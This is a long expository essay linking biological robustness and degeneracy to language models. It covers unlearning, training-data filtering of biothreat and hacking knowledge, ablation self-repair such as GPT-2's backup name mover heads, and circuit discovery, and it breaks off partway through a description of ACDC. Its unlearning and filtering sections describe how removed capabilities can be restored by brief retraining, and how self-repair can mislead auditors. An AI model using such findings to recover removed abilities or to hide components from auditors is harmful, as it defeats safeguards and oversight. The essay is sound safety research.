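The finches regained their songs and the mice learned to manage without V1, so losing a part can start a change. Edelman and Gally thought degeneracy makes evolutionary change possible, and living things are very robust and have kept evolving for more than three billion years. The obvious objection is that robustness should reduce evolvability, which is a system's capacity to produce new, useful, heritable variation. If an organism has a fallback for most of its parts, most mutations will have no visible effect, so natural selection will have little variation to work on and the organism should evolve slowly.

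### Drifting without visible change

The usual answer is that a mutation with no visible effect can still alter what the next mutation will do. In a small example from the genetic code, the codons UCU and UCA both specify serine, so a mutation from one to the other leaves the protein unchanged. But one further mutation can turn UCU, but not UCA, into a codon for phenylalanine, tyrosine or cysteine. UCA can instead become a codon for leucine or a stop signal.

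A genotype is a set of genetic instructions, and a phenotype is the resulting trait. Draghi, Parsons and colleagues (2010) call the set of phenotypes one mutation away an individual's "phenotypic neighbourhood". A neutral network links every pair of genotypes that differ by one mutation and have the same phenotype. A population can drift along this network for many generations, keeping the same phenotype while its phenotypic neighbourhood changes.

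Wagner (2007), in *Robustness and evolvability*, tested the idea on RNA molecules 30 letters long. An RNA molecule folds on itself, and a computer can predict the folded structure from the sequence. Here the sequence is the genotype and the structure is the phenotype. Each letter can change to any of three others, so every sequence has 90 neighbours that differ from it by one letter. Even if only one in a million sequences folds into a given structure, about a trillion sequences do so.

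Wagner found that greater robustness went with lower evolvability among sequences but higher evolvability among structures. In a sample of 75,000 sequences, those that tolerated more mutations had fewer new structures one mutation away (a rank correlation of −0.64). In a sample of 25,000 structures, those whose sequences tolerated more mutations on average had more new structures one mutation away from their networks (a rank correlation of 0.55).

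Some arithmetic shows how both can be true. Suppose half of a sequence's 90 neighbours keep its structure and the other 45 each fold into a different new one. A molecule that never drifted could reach those 45 new structures. Wagner found that sequences on the same network mostly have different new structures around them. When he pooled the new structures around 100 sequences and removed the repeats, a median of 60% remained. A population spread over 100 such sequences could therefore reach about 0.6 × 100 × 45 = 2,700 new structures.

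Much of the positive correlation may reflect the size of the networks. Nobody can search a whole network, so Wagner counted the new structures next to 100 sequences and multiplied by how common the original structure was. Common structures were also more robust, so the multiplication gave robust structures higher estimates. Wagner also measured how easily a random walk would reach a chosen target structure and found that robustness made no difference, so having more new structures within reach didn't make a particular one easier to find.

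Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner (2007), in *Innovation and robustness in complex regulatory gene networks*, found something similar in a model of genes that switch one another on and off. The genotype was the set of interactions between the genes, and the phenotype was the pattern of activity they settled into. Two networks with the same pattern were more than 0.8 apart on average, on a scale from 0 (identical wiring) to 1 (completely different wiring). Most of these networks were nonetheless connected by a series of single changes that left the pattern intact. The more robust networks had fewer new patterns close by, but reaching most of the possible patterns meant moving about halfway across the space of possible networks. The researchers concluded that robustness may hinder innovation in the short term, but that long-term innovation depends on it.

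But neutral networks are not always connected. *Regulatory networks and connected components of the neutral space* (2009) describes a model of gene regulation in which the working networks fell into separate groups, with no path of harmless single changes between them. The serine codons are also split this way. Changing UCU to AGU takes two mutations, and the codon in between specifies either threonine or cysteine. A population that starts in one group may never reach the phenotypes near another, even though both groups do the same job.

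### Are degenerate systems more evolvable than redundant ones?

Spare identical parts also let a system absorb mutations without visible harm, so neutral networks alone don't explain why degeneracy should matter. Whitacre and Bender (2009), in *Degeneracy*, compared redundant and degenerate systems in a simulation. Each system had 16 proteins and eight traits. Each protein could divide ten units of output between two traits, and each trait could draw on four proteins. In the redundant systems, proteins came in groups that served the same two traits, whereas in the degenerate systems two proteins could share one trait but not both. Total capacity was the same in both kinds of system.

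Each mutation disabled one protein, after which the others could redivide their output to cover any shortfall. Whitacre and Bender counted a mutated system as neutral if it stayed within 5% of the original fitness. They measured evolvability as the number of different phenotypes among the systems just outside that limit. After 300,000 steps of searching, the typical results were:

| Measure | Redundant | Degenerate |
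|---|---|---|
| Single losses tolerated at the start | 30% | 38% |
| Size of the neutral network found | 280 | 660 |
| New phenotypes next to it | 90 | 1,900 |

A smaller system shows where the extra robustness comes from. Suppose there are four jobs, A to D, and each protein can do either of two jobs, but only one at a time. Currently, A, B and C each need one protein and D needs none, so one of the four proteins is spare. In a redundant system, two proteins can do A or B, and two can do C or D. If one of the first pair fails, either A or B goes undone, because the spare protein can only do C or D. In a degenerate system, the four proteins can do A or B, B or C, C or D, and D or A. If the protein doing B fails, the one doing A can switch to B, and the spare can take over A. This system can still do all three jobs after losing any one protein.

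The spare protein in that example had no job in common with the one that failed. In their later work on networked buffering, Whitacre and Bender measured how much this indirect help contributes to robustness. When they allowed only proteins that shared a trait with the lost one to respond, the degenerate systems became no more robust than the redundant ones. Chains of reassignment had provided roughly half of the degenerate systems' robustness.

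The result on evolvability is less convincing. Fitness in the model depends only on whether each trait gets enough protein, so the "new phenotypes" are all different protein shortfalls. Whitacre and Bender accept that degeneracy increases the number of ways a system can fail, and suggest that some of the failures might be useful in another environment, but they didn't simulate one. They also considered a population of one, and every mutation removed a function, so no protein could gain a new function. The redundant systems were also bound to produce fewer distinct outcomes, because losing any of several identical proteins has much the same effect.

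The size of the neutral network does not fully explain the difference. When Whitacre and Bender added spare genes, both kinds of system became more robust, but the number of new phenotypes grew substantially only in the degenerate ones. This fits some experience outside biology. Whitacre (2010) notes in *Degeneracy* that engineers often find that making a system more robust makes it harder to adapt, and that programmers who added neutral mutations to simulated evolution usually gained little evolvability. He suggests that designed systems lack parts with partly overlapping functions.

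Laboratory evidence supports the broader link between robustness and evolvability. *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus* (2008) found that robust viruses were better able to evolve heat tolerance. But the experiment did not compare degenerate backups with identical ones, so the simulation is still the main evidence for the claim that degeneracy is a precondition for evolvability.

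### Hidden variation released under stress

Mutations that have no visible effect in ordinary conditions can matter when conditions change. The best-known example involves Hsp90, a protein that helps many other proteins fold correctly. Rutherford and Lindquist (1998), in *Hsp90 as a capacitor for morphological evolution*, impaired Hsp90 in fruit flies and saw various deformities. One strain had defects in the eyes and another in the wings, so the strains must already have differed in ways that Hsp90 had kept hidden. Some of the traits persisted in later generations when the researchers bred from the affected flies.

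Rutherford and Lindquist compared Hsp90 to a capacitor, a device that stores electric charge and releases it later. *Hsp90 depletion goes wild* explains how hidden variation could be released in nature. Stress damages proteins, which increases the demand for Hsp90. When demand exceeds supply, the variation appears, just when a new trait is most likely to be useful.

Most of the traits that researchers have released this way in animals are harmful. Sayed, Şahin and colleagues (2025) report an exception in *HSP90 as an evolutionary capacitor drives adaptive eye size reduction via atonal*. They knocked down the main gene for Hsp90 in male flour beetles, and some of the grandchildren had eyes less than half the normal size. A drug that blocks Hsp90 produced the same trait. The trait was still inherited after Hsp90 had returned to normal, and the researchers traced it to the gene atonal. Under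 constant light, small-eyed pairs averaged 24.3 offspring, compared with 18.3 for their normal-eyed siblings. Under a normal cycle of light and dark, there was no significant difference.

Researchers dispute whether Hsp90 makes organisms robust to mutation in general. *Selection Transforms the Landscape of Genetic Variation Interacting with Hsp90* notes that some mutations have an effect only when Hsp90 is working, so impairing it can hide differences as well as reveal them. *Mutational robustness and the role of buffer genes in evolvability* (Tawfeeq, Voordeckers and colleagues, 2024) reports a further objection, that disabling almost any gene might expose some hidden variation. The beetle result doesn't depend on this dispute, because it shows only that a population can carry a useful trait without displaying it. The beetles are also not an example of degeneracy, since Hsp90 helps other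 proteins work but does not perform their functions.

### Yeast that evolved without a missing gene

Evolution can also compensate for the permanent loss of a part. Szamecz, Boross and colleagues (2014), in *The Genomic Landscape of Compensatory Evolution*, took 187 yeast strains that each lacked one gene and grew at least 10% more slowly than normal. They started four populations from each strain and let them evolve for 104 days, or about 400 generations. For comparison, they also let 22 populations of normal yeast evolve for the same time.

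By the end, the deletion strains grew 23% faster on average, compared with 5% for the normal yeast. For 68% of the deletions, at least one of the four populations improved disproportionately more than the normal yeast, which was the researchers' test for compensation. The strains that started slowest were the most likely to pass it.

Hardly any of them recovered by using an existing substitute. Strains whose missing gene had a duplicate were no more likely to recover than the others. The researchers sequenced 41 of the evolved populations and found only one clear case of a duplicate taking over. Yeast without the gene RPL6B had gained an extra copy of the stretch of DNA that carries its nearly identical duplicate, RPL6A. Other populations improved through mutations that damaged a different gene. In yeast without RPB9, a mutation cut short the gene WHI2, and deliberately deleting WHI2 partly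 restored growth.

On average, two populations that started from the same strain shared only 5.3% of their mutated genes. That was still far more than the 0.1% shared by populations that had lost different genes, and the mutations tended to fall in genes with related functions. How a population can recover therefore depends on which genes it lost, but there are usually many ways.

Growth recovered, but the cells did not return to their original state. In eight evolved populations, typically only 10% to 30% of the genes whose activity had changed after the deletion had moved significantly back towards normal. The mutations that accumulated during evolution could also do harm once the deleted gene was restored. This happened in three of the four populations that had evolved without the gene MDM34 before the researchers put it back.

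Some side effects appeared only in other environments. Szamecz and colleagues grew 237 evolved populations in 14 conditions. The populations grew better than the strains they came from in 52% of cases and worse in 8%. Populations that had lost the same gene also differed more from one another in new conditions than in the medium they had evolved in. One mutation that compensated for the loss of MDM34 stopped working in acid, and deleting WHI2 no longer helped when the researchers added the drug cycloheximide.

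It's hard to predict which mutations will help. *The Adaptive Landscape of Genetic Interaction Network Has No Impact on Yeast* reports that many of the gene losses in such experiments should not have affected growth, judging by Costanzo's map of double knockouts. Either some of those mutations were not compensating for anything, or the map misses effects that matter during evolution. *Genetic interaction network has a very limited impact on the evolutionary trajectories* reaches a similarly cautious conclusion after a detailed study of two deletion strains. Recovery is well documented, but these results cast doubt on some of the proposed routes to it.

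A strain that has recovered may also depend on different genes. Yeast cells without the gene BEM1 can barely set a direction for growth, but deleting two more genes, BEM3 and NRP1, almost fully restores this ability. Kingma, Glazenburg and colleagues (2026), in *Global genetic rewiring during compensatory evolution in the yeast polarity network*, disrupted genes throughout the genome in normal yeast and in this triple mutant. For 883 genes, more than 13% of the total, the two strains differed in how well they tolerated the disruption. The mutant was more tolerant of losing about half of these genes and less tolerant of losing the rest. Many of the 883 genes had no clear connection to the direction of growth.

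The yeast had to grow on a different sugar during part of this experiment, which may account for some of the differences. Even so, if neural networks behave similarly, an auditor who has mapped the important components of a model can't assume the map is still accurate after the model recovers from a deletion.

### Do language models relearn what they have lost?

The yeast results suggest that removing the main route to an ability leaves enough behind for a little further training to restore it. Machine unlearning is a good way to test this prediction. Unlike an ablation, it makes a lasting change to a trained model's weights, to remove some knowledge or ability while trying to leave everything else intact.

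If a model quickly regains what it lost, there are at least three possible reasons:

- It had a second route to the ability, and the unlearning left that route intact.
- The unlearning suppressed the original route without destroying it.
- The ability was really gone, but the model was capable enough to learn it again quickly.

Only the first of these explanations involves a fallback. Retraining the model on everything it was meant to forget can't show which explanation is right, because the training supplies the answers. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by retraining models on some of the forgotten facts and testing them on others. They chose facts that could not be guessed from one another. For example, learning one stranger's year of birth doesn't help you guess another's. If the model then gets the second year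 right, it must have kept the information somewhere.

When the knowledge came from the models' original training, the retrained models regained 88% of their earlier accuracy on facts they had not been shown again. Guessing can inflate such percentages. For example, a model that answers 80% of four-option questions correctly before unlearning and 70% after retraining has regained 88% of its accuracy. But guessing alone would give 25%. Measured from that baseline, the model has regained 45 of 55 points, or 82%, so most of the knowledge had survived by either measure.

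Deeb and Roger also found that facts taught to a model in a later round of training were easier to remove, so a developer who tests an unlearning method only on recently added facts may overestimate how well it works. Well-known facts may be harder to remove because they appear many times and in many contexts during the original training, which leads the model to store them in several ways. That would be degeneracy, but the experiment did not test whether the model stored the facts in more than one way.

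*From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui et al., 2025), a later study, included the comparison needed to rule out fast learning. The researchers tried to make image classifiers forget particular training examples. Accuracy on those examples fell to about 50%, then rose to nearly 100% when the networks were trained further on only the examples they were supposed to remember. Networks trained from the start without the forgotten examples stayed at about 50%. General ability was the same in both cases, so the difference must have come from something left in the weights.

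*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), by Lee, Foote and colleagues, shows that an ability can remain even when a model's behaviour looks right. They trained a language model to imitate another that had never seen the unwanted material, which is as good a target as unlearning could have. A few steps of further training still brought the ability back. But when they trained a new network, starting from random weights, to imitate the outputs of an unlearned model, it learned the wanted behaviour without the hidden ability, which had evidently remained in the unlearned model's weights.

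So the prediction holds for the unlearning methods in these experiments, but the experiments don't show that degeneracy is the reason. Suppression of the original route would explain the results just as well as an intact second route. To distinguish between these explanations, researchers could compare the components the ability depended on before unlearning with those it depends on after it returns. If the components are the same, the original route was probably only suppressed. If they are different, the model either already had a second route or built one during retraining, and examining the weights from before retraining might show which.

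The comparison with yeast is also loose. Szamecz and colleagues' strains had completely lost a gene and had to find another way to grow, whereas the unlearned models seem to have kept much of what they were supposed to lose. In that respect they are more like the beetles, which already had the trait in hidden form.

### Removing the data before training

Removing the relevant material from the training data before a model learns from it is a closer parallel to deleting a gene. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats and trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. They then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million tokens of such text, more than ten times better than models with safeguards added after training. They showed no decline in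 unrelated abilities.

This makes it less likely that fast learning explains the quick recoveries after unlearning, at least for specialised knowledge. If a capable model could easily learn such knowledge from scratch, the filtered models should have done so. But filtering gives limited protection, because the filtered models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt. A model with a search tool might therefore not need to have learned it.

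Removing data seems to work much less well for hacking. The Chinese company Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web (October 2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that this reduced the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model had scored 33%, so removing the material cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement.

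The filter may have missed some of the material, and a test score alone can't show how much. But hacking ability would probably survive even a thorough filter, because finding a weakness in a program mostly requires understanding how programs work, and Moonshot could hardly remove that from a model meant to write code. Filtering is more likely to work on facts about a particular pathogen, because a model can't work them out from general knowledge of biology.

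Kimi resembles the yeast more than the unlearned models do in this respect, since it reached much the same result without one of the usual components. It needed no dedicated backup for hacking because abilities it had acquired for other purposes were enough. Filtering training data should therefore be better at blocking knowledge that a model must be given than skills it can build from other abilities. This would be wrong if models trained without material on cyberattacks regained their lost points as slowly as O'Brien and colleagues' models learned about biological threats.

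## What happens when a component of a language model is removed?

Kimi could develop hacking ability from other material during training, but an ablated model gets no further training in which to compensate for the missing component. Even so, removing a component that seems to produce an answer often leaves the answer almost unaffected. Later components offset part of the effect of the ablation, which researchers call self-repair.

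Researchers first noticed this effect in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, on a task called indirect object identification. A typical prompt is "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the next word should be "Mary". The model has to find the name that appears only once and repeat it. GPT-2 small gets about 80% of such prompts right, according to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026).

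### Heads that take over

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes a circuit that a language model uses to complete a sentence with the correct name. Some attention heads detect that a name has appeared twice. Others stop later heads from attending to that name. Name mover heads then copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers removed the name movers, some heads that do not normally copy the name began to do so. The researchers called these backup name mover heads.

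Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, measured how much the backups help. In the intact model, the right name's score was 2.57 higher than the wrong one's on average, and removing three name movers reduced this lead only to 2.29. Eight backup heads added 0.57 to the lead before the removal and 1.68 after it. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as expected from removing each group separately, which a geneticist would call a negative interaction.

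To check that the backups' extra output was protecting the answer, the group removed the name movers again but held the backups at their values in the intact model. The lead fell by a further 0.57.

### Direct and total effects

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found something similar in a model with seven billion parameters. They gave it 1,209 factual statements to complete, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played, and removed one attention layer at a time. In one case, they removed layer 18 and layer 20 contributed more to the answer. They called this the Hydra effect.

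Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to rely on any one of them. But the model in the Hydra experiments also showed self-repair, although it was trained without dropout.

To measure self-repair, researchers compare two effects of a component:

- The direct effect is how much the component's own output adds to the answer's score, with every other component held at its usual value.
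- The total effect is how much the score changes when they remove the component and let everything after it respond.

If nothing later in the model responds, removing a component should cost exactly its direct effect. Self-repair is the difference:

self-repair = change in score − change in direct effect.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of an attention head whose output adds 0.5 to the score of the correct word. If removing the head lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If removing it lowered the score by 0.8, self-repair would be −0.3, because later components would have made the drop larger.

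A large gap between a component's direct and total effects does not prove that the model has a fallback. McGrath and colleagues explain why with two toy networks. Suppose a component adds 10 to an answer's score. In one network, a later component cancels that contribution, so the score is 0 both before and after the ablation. In the other, a later component adds 10 only when the first is missing, so the score is 10 both before and after. In both networks, the first component has a direct effect of 10 and a total effect of zero, which gives a self-repair of 10. But only the second network has a fallback, because in the first network the component never influenced the answer.

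Both patterns occur in real models. In the Hydra experiments, later layers restored about 70% of the lost score when the researchers removed attention layers in the middle of the model. When they removed earlier layers, much of the recovery came from other attention layers contributing more. When they removed layer 23 of 32, nearly all of it came from MLP layers that had been lowering the answer's score and now lowered it less. An auditor who read the 70% as the strength of the model's fallbacks would therefore overestimate them. For GPT-2's name movers, the better evidence of a fallback is that the right name still led by 2.29 after their removal.

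### How common and how reliable is self-repair?

Removing a whole layer is drastic, and the early experiments covered only names and facts. Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads while models read ordinary text. They tested Pythia-1B, a model with about a billion parameters, on a million tokens. They found self-repair in several families of models, mostly when the removed head was in a later layer. The repair was usually incomplete, so removing a head still did some damage on average.

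Results varied a lot around the averages. For the same head, self-repair could be almost absent on one token and so strong on another that the model did better without the head. Some heads had large direct effects, but these hardly predicted how much damage removing the heads would do. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was unlikely to have a single explanation or follow simple rules.

They were less worried about how self-repair affects the search for circuits. A few components usually matter far more than the rest, so an important one will still stand out even if self-repair hides half of its effect. This is reasonable when a researcher wants a rough list of important components, but it is less reassuring for an auditor who wants to know whether a component matters at all, because self-repair can be complete on some narrow sets of prompts.

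### Three ways to hide a loss

**Rescaling.** Before a transformer computes its final scores, it divides the residual stream by a measure of the stream's size. This step is called layer normalisation. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything that remains counts for more. If S is the size before the ablation and S′ the size afterwards, and no later component changes its output, then

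change in score ≈ (S/S′ − 1) × original score − (S/S′) × direct effect.

Suppose the correct word's score is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head then changes the score by 0.02 × 10 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.31. Without rescaling, the change would be −0.5, so shrinking the stream by 2% offsets more than a third of the loss.

Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average in many layers, though they consider the figure rough. Rescaling differs from a fallback because it multiplies every word's score by the same factor, so it cannot make the right answer the top-scoring word again once another word scores higher.

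In erasure, some neurons subtract part of what earlier components have added. If a head adds 1 to a word's score and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7, removing the head also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3.

A few neurons can account for much of this compensation. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each layer, Rushing and Nanda looked at the text where one head mattered most. In more than 40% of cases, a single neuron in the last layer offset at least a tenth of the head's direct effect. But the neurons that compensate change with the text. In a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten strongest on more than 16% of the tokens examined, so finding the compensating neurons on one prompt does little to identify them on the next.

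*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) examines head 10.7 (layer 10, head 7) in GPT-2 small. If earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, this head lowers the word's score, which makes the model less overconfident about copying. Removing a head that copies words leaves 10.7 with less to suppress. The researchers estimate that this reduced suppression explains 39% of self-repair in a narrow task.

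### Why repair damage that never happens?

Nobody ablates a model during normal use, so McGrath and colleagues were surprised that a model would use any of its capacity for self-repair. They speculated that training might occasionally break components and so favor models that can compensate. A simpler explanation is that the components responsible for self-repair have other uses. Copy suppression, for instance, improves predictions in the intact model, and self-repair is a side effect.

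*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) provides broader evidence for this explanation. In five of the seven model families studied, layers in ordinary use partly reversed what the previous layer had written. When the researchers doubled one layer's output, the next layer's opposition grew nearly in proportion. When they removed the output, the next layer sometimes wrote in the same direction as the missing output.

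In one model that Patrawala and colleagues followed through training, this opposition was absent after 5% of training and had begun to appear by 21%, so the model had learned it. They suggest that each layer produces several interpretations of a token and the next layer removes those that do not fit the context, but they did not test this. GPT-2 lacks this opposition, so the opposition cannot explain GPT-2's backup name movers.

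Rushing and Nanda suggest a possible explanation, which is that many layers refine a draft of the answer held in the residual stream. A head that can copy a name would then do so only if no earlier head had already done it. In support of this, they found that the backup heads also copy names in ordinary text when the model is intact. The backups also started copying names when they received the version of the stream that the name movers normally read.

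Name movers and backups therefore seem to be degenerate in the strict sense, since they can do the same job but normally do it under different conditions. Rushing and Nanda noticed, however, that models did not seem to compensate for the loss of heads with certain basic jobs, such as finding the previous token.

### Treating an ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair does have a single explanation. They think the components that appear to compensate for the removed one were already responding to it in a fixed proportion. An ordinary ablation does not reveal this because it compares the model only before and after the removal.

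They asked four models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, whether short factual statements were true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed in a single fact. In each model, one or two neurons, which the researchers call the core, accounted for 53% to 57% of the right verdict's lead over the wrong one. Instead of deleting the core, they set it to a series of values and expressed each value as a dose:

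dose = (v − m) / h.

Here v is the value they chose, m is the midpoint between the neuron's normal activations on the two partner statements, and h is half the difference between those activations, taken as the current statement's minus its partner's. Suppose a core neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so that m is 4 and h is 2. For the true statement:

- Leaving the neuron at 6 gives a dose of (6 − 4)/2 = 1, which is the intact model.
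- Setting it to 4 gives a dose of 0. The neuron no longer carries any information about which statement the model is reading.
- Setting it to 2 gives a dose of −1. The neuron now signals the opposite verdict.

At each dose, the researchers measured what later units contributed to the verdict. They replaced a unit's activation with the one it had on the partner statement, with the partner's core shifted by the same fraction, and recorded how far the right verdict's lead fell. A positive contribution means the unit supported the right verdict, and a negative one means it opposed it. The results roughly followed a straight line:

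contribution = own + slope × dose.

"Own" is what the unit contributes when the core carries no information, and the slope is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal, and a unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, which opposes it.

One neuron near the end of Google's Gemma-2-9B has an own value of −0.195 and a slope of −0.653. Its line gives these contributions:

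- Intact model (dose 1): −0.195 − 0.653 = −0.85
- Core signal removed (dose 0): −0.20
- Core signal reversed (dose −1): −0.195 + 0.653 = +0.46

In the intact model, this neuron opposes the right verdict. Removing the core's signal raises the neuron's contribution to the right verdict by 0.65, which an ordinary ablation study would record as compensation, but the neuron still slightly opposes that verdict. It starts to support the right verdict only below a dose of about −0.3, when the core is already signalling the wrong verdict.

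### How well does the line fit?

Of the 81 units tested, 68 had reliable slopes (52 counterweights and 16 relays). Of the other 13, seven had slopes close to zero and six narrowly missed the threshold. The researchers had picked the units because their weights raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "wrong" and "lie", so the ratio of counterweights to relays may be quite different among a model's other components.

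Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the contributions at doses of 1, 0 and −1, then used it to predict the contributions at ½ and −½. The typical error was 9% of a unit's range, and the lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation, depending on the model.

They could also partly predict the slopes without running the model. The slope tended to be steeper when the direction in which the core writes to the residual stream more closely matched the direction that the later unit reads, with rank correlations from 0.55 to 0.82. However, the match does not show whether a unit is a counterweight or a relay. It predicts the size of the unit's contribution in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope, so it may not be specific to the slope.

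The most independent test used GPT-2's name circuit, which other researchers had already mapped. Ahmad and colleagues varied two name movers and measured the circuit's ten heads in later layers. Seven followed the law, and all seven were counterweights, including five backup name movers. The copy-suppression head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89.

Two of the remaining heads barely responded. The third had a curved response, which became nearly straight when the researchers controlled head 10.7 along with the name movers. The response had curved because 10.7 was absorbing much of the signal before it reached that head.

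A unit with a negative slope can still support the answer. Together, the backup heads support the right name even in the intact model. They are counterweights only in the sense that they support it more when the name movers' signal weakens. They can serve as a fallback, whereas the Gemma neuron mostly just stops suppressing the right answer.

### Was the compensation there all along?

Ahmad and colleagues conclude that ablation releases an existing response rather than recruiting a new one. This fits the backup heads better than the usual description of them as dormant. Gong and colleagues, who call them dormant, found that the backups contributed steadily more as more name movers were removed. The eight backups together were already adding 0.57 to the right name's lead before any ablation.

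The straight lines are weaker evidence than they appear, though. The doses of ½ and −½ fall between doses the researchers had already measured, so predicting their effects shows only that the response is smooth. Joining neighbouring measurements predicted the new ones with about a quarter of the line's squared error, and a gentle curve did even better. For the Gemma neuron, the line gives a contribution of −0.85 in the intact model, but the measured average was about −1.07.

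Each measurement is also an average over hundreds of statements, which could hide sudden switches. Suppose a backup is either off or on, adds 1 when it is on, and switches on at a different dose for each statement. If those doses are spread evenly between 1 and −1, the backup will be on for a quarter of the statements at a dose of ½, half at 0 and three-quarters at −½. Its average contributions are 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which form a straight line even though its response to each statement is all or nothing. Researchers would have to examine the response to each statement separately to rule this out.

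The lines also hold only for doses from 1 to −1. Beyond −1, most responses levelled off, and only ten of the 68 units stayed on their lines. Ahmad and colleagues accept that some components might do nothing in the intact model and respond only to an ablation. Their test could easily have missed such components, because it covered only units connected with words for truth and falsehood. It also covered only one kind of question with a one-word answer, for which one or two neurons carried half the signal. Behaviour that takes many words, such as refusing a request and explaining why, may not depend on so few neurons.

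Copy suppression and erasure are both kinds of counterweight, so the law gives the size of their responses, and the earlier explanations are still useful for describing what they do. Rescaling is a separate mechanism, and it explained at most 4.5% of the change in contribution for the true-or-false units that Ahmad and colleagues checked. But they had reversed the core's signal instead of deleting it, which need not shrink the residual stream, so the figure does not apply to ordinary ablations. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers in GPT-2 while holding the normalisation fixed, the backups' importance still grew by about 80% as much as it did without the normalisation fixed.

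Overall, the evidence favours standing backup for the name movers and for most of the units in the true-or-false task. It doesn't rule out that models have components that switch on only after a loss.

Even a standing backup can be hard to find. Gong and colleagues ranked GPT-2's heads in several ways, using measurements of each head in the intact model. The best ranking placed a random backup above a random other head 67% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They then measured the effect of ablating each head with and without the name movers present, and ranked the heads by how much the effect grew when the name movers were removed. This raised the figure to 94%. Removing other groups of three heads instead, whose removal did similar damage, gave only 40%, so the test depends on knowing which components the backups back up.

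That figure may overstate how well the method works in general. In 12 further tests on name movers and three other kinds of head, the method's ranking correlated positively with the measured repair 11 times, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

### Different ablations give different doses

The dose also helps explain why researchers get different results from different kinds of ablation. Take the core neuron with activations of 6 and 2, suppose that its average over all statements is 4, and suppose that a counterweight follows the Gemma neuron's line. For a true statement, the common methods then compare as follows:

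| Method | Core set to | Dose | Counterweight's contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 6 | 1 | −0.85 |
| Mean ablation | 4 | 0 | −0.20 |
| Swap with the false partner | 2 | −1 | +0.46 |
| Zero ablation | 0 | −2 | Outside the fitted range |
| Resampling from similar statements | About 6 or about 2 | About 1 or −1 | About −0.85 or +0.46 |

Zero ablation here pushes the neuron well past the value that signals the opposite verdict, even though it sounds like the purest form of removal. The neurons in Yavuz's experiment on capital cities are an extreme case. Their activations were nearly the same for every question, so h would be close to zero and setting the activations to zero would be an enormous dose.

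Mean ablation is closer to neutral on average but can be far from neutral for individual prompts. If the neuron's activations on another pair of statements are 5.2 and 4.8, then m is 5 and h is 0.2. Setting the neuron to its overall average of 4 gives a dose of (4 − 5)/0.2 = −5. Ahmad and colleagues found doses of about this size in their data. When they mean-ablated GPT-2's two name movers, the dose fell outside the normal range on 40% of prompt pairs for one head and 8% for the other.

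Resampling from similar statements leaves the signal almost unchanged about half the time and reverses it the other half, so the measured effect will vary a lot even if each unit's effect is exactly linear in the change to its signal. A specialised neuron is often close to zero on unrelated text, so resampling from such text is more like zero ablation with added noise. Rushing and Nanda used unrelated text, so some of the variation they saw may have come from uncontrolled differences in how much resampling changed the activations.

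The ablation method also affects rescaling. Rushing and Nanda ablated a head in a small model on the tokens where the head mattered most. The residual stream shrank on all of these tokens under zero ablation, on 99% under mean ablation and on 91% under resampling. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the correct word's score even though the head had been helping to predict it. No attention or MLP layer came after this head, so rescaling must have been responsible.

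### The closest biological parallel

The backup heads behave much like the mouse gene Rpl22l1, which becomes more active when the protein that inhibits it is missing. The name movers' output similarly seems to inhibit the backup heads, which respond when that output weakens. Transcriptional adaptation is a poorer match because the breakdown of faulty RNA triggers it, rather than the absence of the protein.

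Components that counteract others, such as the Gemma neuron, have no such parallel among the gene knockouts, because counteracting less is not the same as replacing the missing part.

Self-repair supports the prediction that ablating one component will often make it look less important than it is, at least for heads in later layers. Removing the name movers and their backups together also does more damage than expected from their separate effects. But researchers chose those heads because they already suspected a connection, so the result cannot show whether about 2% of randomly chosen pairs would interact this way, the rate predicted from the yeast figures.

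Ablating a component, like briefly silencing a brain area, gives the rest of the system no time to adjust. The 2.29 lead that remained without the name movers therefore reflects only what GPT-2's existing weights could sustain immediately.

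## Does a trained model have one circuit for each behaviour?

GPT-2's name task shows that a model can have more than one set of components pushing towards the right answer. Researchers still tend to write about "the" circuit for a task, partly because the programs they use to find circuits stop once they have found one.

### How a search arrives at one circuit

These programs treat the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP blocks, and an edge joins two nodes when the later one reads what the earlier one wrote to the residual stream. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 edges. A widely used program called ACDC starts at the output, works backwards and does the following for each edge:

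1. It replaces the signal along the edge, usually with the signal from a corrupted prompt that does not call for the behaviour.
2. It measures how much the model's predictions change.
3. If the change is below a set threshold, it deletes the edge for the rest of the search.

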